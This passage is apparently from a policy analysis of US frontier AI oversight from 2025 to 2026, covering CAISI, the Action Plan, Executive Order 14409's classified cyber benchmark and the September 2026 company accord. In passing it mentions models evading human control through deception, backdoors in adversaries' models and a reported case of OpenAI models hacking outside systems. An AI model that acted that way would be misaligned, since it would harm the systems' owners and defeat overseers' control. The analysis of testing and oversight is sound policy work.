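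He was as critical of Biden's rules for agencies as Hammond had been in 2024. He wrote that they imposed a multi-part approval process on "even the most rudimentary AI systems". He wanted the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Musk then led, to drive AI adoption instead.

### The Action Plan and Dean Ball

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. On the same day, Trump revoked another Biden order, on AI data centres, which he had left in place in January. In its filing, FAI had asked him to replace that order with one without its clean energy requirements.

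Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, now works at FAI but did not then. In November 2024 he was a research fellow at George Mason University. He told TIME that Trump might cut regulations to speed up data centre construction, and that the country would need far more energy and chips. He also described a split among Republicans between supporters of open-source AI and "China hawks" who wanted to ban it for frontier models. He joined the White House science office as a senior policy adviser in April 2025, after the public had submitted suggestions for the plan. The three presidential advisers named in Executive Order 14179 were formally responsible for the plan. Ball left the government in August and became a senior fellow at FAI.

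The plan is therefore the administration's work, not FAI's, and FAI published its reaction before Ball joined. In FAI's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, dated 24 July 2025, the person who wrote the March filing called the plan "a breath of fresh air" compared with Biden's order or the European Union's AI Act. He particularly liked its instruction that agencies give language models to all employees whose work could benefit. As he read it, chief AI officers would now have to justify withholding a tool, whereas before they had to justify allowing one. He also welcomed the plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and its proposal to steer discretionary AI funding away from states with hostile regulations.

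His one major complaint about the plan's free speech section was that it had no strategy for protecting privacy and civil liberties. AI makes surveillance and censorship much cheaper for governments, and he had asked in March for a systematic review of that danger.

The plan included part of what he wanted on frontier models. It proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies and the government could share information about threats, and it confirmed a role for federal model testing, but it did not bring back compulsory reports. He thought extremely powerful autonomous systems were plausible within 18 months, and he wrote that basic monitoring of the top companies had "long been my primary recommendation". He credited those companies with sharing information voluntarily so far, but argued that omitting or delaying it "shouldn't even be an option".

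## June 2025 to late 2026: from AI Safety Institute to CAISI, and the return of model testing

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order because the text of the order had not created it. The institute kept its name until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What Lutnick kept and changed

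In the announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The plans he set out for CAISI were much milder than his rhetoric. It would stay inside NIST, the standards agency, where it would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, test their models, and write guidance on measuring and improving security. Like AISI, it was given no power to demand a model from a company.

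Lutnick did narrow CAISI's focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had also named nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that evade human control through deception. The words "such as" leave room for these, but Lutnick did not mention them. He also did not mention standards for authenticating AI-generated content, one of the first tasks planned for AISI.

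Much of the new work concerned other countries. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last duty is in tension with testing, because an office that argues for American companies abroad has a reason to keep quiet when one of their models does badly in a test.

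Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and attributed this to support from both parties and from industry. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School was less sure. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) wrote that the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and he found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. A month later, Carvao (2025) wrote that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

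On testing for dangerous abilities, MacKenzie's reading is closer to the text. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that testing and guidance would continue, with more attention to the potential of commercial AI. But Carvao is right about the purposes surrounding the testing. The change was a loss for people who had valued AISI as a public check on AI companies, though it took little from those who mainly wanted the government to know whether a model could help make a pathogen.

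### The Action Plan's tasks for CAISI

Seven weeks after the renaming, the White House released its AI Action Plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including the nuclear and radiological risks that Lutnick had left out. CAISI was to work with the models' developers and with other agencies that had relevant expertise. It was also to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions, and to assess the danger of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure.

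Other tasks were meant to advance the science of testing. Under the plan, CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. It would also work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study how models work internally and how to keep them under control.

All of this still depended on companies' cooperation. CAISI's responsibilities grew faster than its powers because a White House plan cannot appropriate money or legally require companies to hand over models.

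### What FAI's people wanted from the institute

Hammond said in November 2024 that only fringe voices wanted to close AISI, and he was right that it would survive. In its March 2025 filing, FAI wanted to give the institute a larger job, in which it would help build the benchmarks that were to replace Biden's compute thresholds.

In his June statement, Lutnick attacked censorship but kept the security tests, a split similar to the filing's distinction between AI safety and "AI ethics". Nothing shows that he took the idea from FAI.

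CAISI still fell short of the filing's request for compulsory disclosure, because it relies on agreements that a company can decline. The author made the same complaint about the Action Plan in July.

Dean Ball worked on the Action Plan as a government employee, before he joined FAI, so the tasks it set for CAISI are poor evidence of his own opinions. FAI does not appear to have published an organisational position on CAISI's budget or on writing CAISI into law.

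### Claude Mythos Preview and the second thoughts of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software. The White House soon changed its approach to testing. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group that could oversee testing of powerful models before release. In *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) published a response from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre called the move a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", and the institute described Mythos as a wake-up call.

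Later in May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, but he signed an order less than two weeks afterwards (Fortune, 2026). The delay seems to have changed little. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. At some point in the drafting, the early access requested of companies fell from 90 days to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

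### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about cybersecurity. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to strengthen their defences and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and coordinate the patches. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

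Section 3 brought back a federal process for frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". And they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

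- ask the government whether a model under development meets that definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early in order to secure critical infrastructure.

The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part through the NIST director, whom the lead agencies must consult on the benchmark and framework as a whole, but who is not on the list of officials to consult on designating a model.

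This was a modest role for an office that Lutnick had called industry's "primary point of contact" in government a year earlier. A plausible reason is that Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, and the June benchmark is classified. CAISI can therefore keep testing models under its own agreements, including for biological and chemical risks that the June benchmark doesn't cover. But an intelligence agency makes the decision that triggers the new process.

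In a comparison of AI safety initiatives, Goryachev lists the framework as finalised by early August, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part. He also thinks the companies gained some influence over the threshold, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### How the June design differs from Biden's

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What selects a model | Dangerous abilities in principle; more than 10^26 training operations in practice | A classified test of cyber capability |
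| Is it binding? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security, ownership of weights and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| When | During training and planning, on an ongoing basis | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

A test of ability avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which misses models that become dangerous through efficient training or long reasoning. An excellent hacking model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have fallen below Biden's interim threshold, but the NSA could designate it. However, the June order does not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations that is mediocre at hacking and very good at designing pathogens, because the order's benchmark measures only cyber capability. Biden's order would have covered that model.

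The test also depends on the companies' cooperation. The NSA cannot test an unfinished model it has no access to, so a developer that stays out of the June framework might avoid designation at least until release.

The June order replaced compute with a test of ability, which moved it closer to FAI's March 2025 filing. But the order's benchmark is secret, covers one danger and puts the NSA at the centre, whereas the filing described a published record that covered several dangers and put AISI at the centre. The order's fixed threshold does avoid a gap in the filing's example, which might have exempted a dangerous model that did not beat the record.

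The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad legal definition of frontier AI burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. Using a test instead of a compute threshold does not remove this problem. If the test's threshold stays fixed while models improve, more of them will cross it each year, much as growing training runs would have crossed 10^26.

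#### Obligation and leverage

Section 3(c) of the June order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Biden's order did not require a licence either, but it did require companies to report, whereas the June order lets them withhold everything.

Even so, the government had other ways to influence companies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days that same June because of the US government. Section 3 gave officials no power to require this, and another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary framework would have had that episode in mind.

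#### Access and timing

The government learns more from access to a model than from a company's own account of its tests. Federal experts can try attacks that the developer did not think of, and they do not have to trust the developer's choice of what to report. Biden's order could not compel companies to provide this access.

Under the June order, however, the government does not ask companies about planned training runs or how they protect their model weights from theft. The order's security provisions cover the government's handling of a model that a developer lends it. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model months before the developer offers it for testing, and questions like those in Biden's order would be more useful for preventing that.

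Fortune described the June process as vetting for up to a month before public release. The order counts back from the planned release to other trusted partners, which comes earlier, so federal testers might see a model well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer its model only two days before the partners received it and still comply with the order's wording.

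### Which of Hammond's arguments each design meets

Hammond's main argument in 2023 and 2024 was for early warning. Biden's order provided this fairly well by requiring companies to disclose training that they were only planning. The June order provides it poorly because notice is voluntary and thirty days, though it may be enough to patch some software, is too short for Congress or an agency to prepare a new policy.

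He also wanted rules that would apply only to a few frontier developers, and both designs do this. The June order involves less paperwork for companies, though lending the government an unreleased model is more sensitive than filling in a survey.

The June order fits two of Hammond's other points better. He had predicted that compute would stop being a useful proxy, and Trump's order does not use it. He had also wanted to draw on the Defense Department's special abilities, and in 2026 the NSA, which is part of that department, runs the assessment. But Trump did not use the Defense Production Act, though Hammond would have liked him to.

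Neither design includes agency supervision of outside safety audits, which Hammond proposed in July 2023. In September 2026, the companies signed an agreement that did include outside evaluators.

### The accord and the order of 29 September 2026

Trump issued two documents on 29 September, and Compton (2026) reported them as separate measures in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. One, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was a short agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The other was an executive order about terminology.

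According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, including OpenAI models that had hacked outside systems. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, among them reviews by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

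Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also described the commitments as voluntary. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objected to this in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is serious because restricting what auditors may ask limits what an audit can find. Published accounts of the accord describe no role for CAISI, although it had two years' experience, including its time as AISI, of arranging tests with developers.

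The order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the new term and gave the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. None of the order's reported provisions concern model testing or CAISI.

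Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that it would include Vice President Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Trump gave the lead to an intelligence official, as he had in the June order.

#### FAI adopts the term and narrows it

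FAI responded to the new vocabulary on 2 November by renaming its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond announced the change for the organisation in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* and offered a browser extension that swaps the words on any web page.

But FAI uses the term differently from the White House. Hammond defines super intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. He writes that artificial intelligence is an umbrella term that also covers chess engines and spam filters, and he recommends that "this and any future presidential administration" avoid conflating the two. Trump's order conflated them by attaching the new name to the old, broad definition.

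The disagreement matters for testing. If Congress wrote a testing requirement for "super intelligence" using the order's definition, it could cover a spam filter.

Hammond does not discuss CAISI, the June order or the accord in his announcement, and FAI does not appear to have responded separately to any of them. He does list recent FAI work on related dangers, including the greater risk of cyberattacks and the possibility that untested agents on government systems have "secret loyalties". Both dangers are reasons for more federal testing, although he does not say in the announcement who should carry it out.

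### Policy that changes with the president

Thierer's objection that a later president can easily undo an executive order also applies to the June 2026 order. A successor could also leave the order in place but quietly raise the classified threshold until it covered nothing. The accord is even weaker, because a company can abandon a moral commitment at any time.

Biden and Trump differed more in language than in policy. The administration still boasted of eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order. Yet within 17 months of the repeal, it was asking the same few companies to let the government examine their strongest models. The country had lost continuity in the meantime. Commerce had begun compulsory reporting in January 2024,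 but by June 2026 the government was designing a new process from scratch.

Congress could make some of this last. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, in the week of the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could still neglect CAISI but could not abolish it without Congress.

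Another possibility was a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body.

Hammond does not appear to have answered the objection about executive orders directly, but his earlier writing contains a partial answer. He wanted rules for frontier models to be temporary, and on that view a president's ability to replace an outdated threshold quickly is an advantage. This answer works for thresholds but much less well for the people who do the testing, because they need years to build expertise and gain the companies' trust. A short statute for CAISI could protect that work without fixing any threshold in law.
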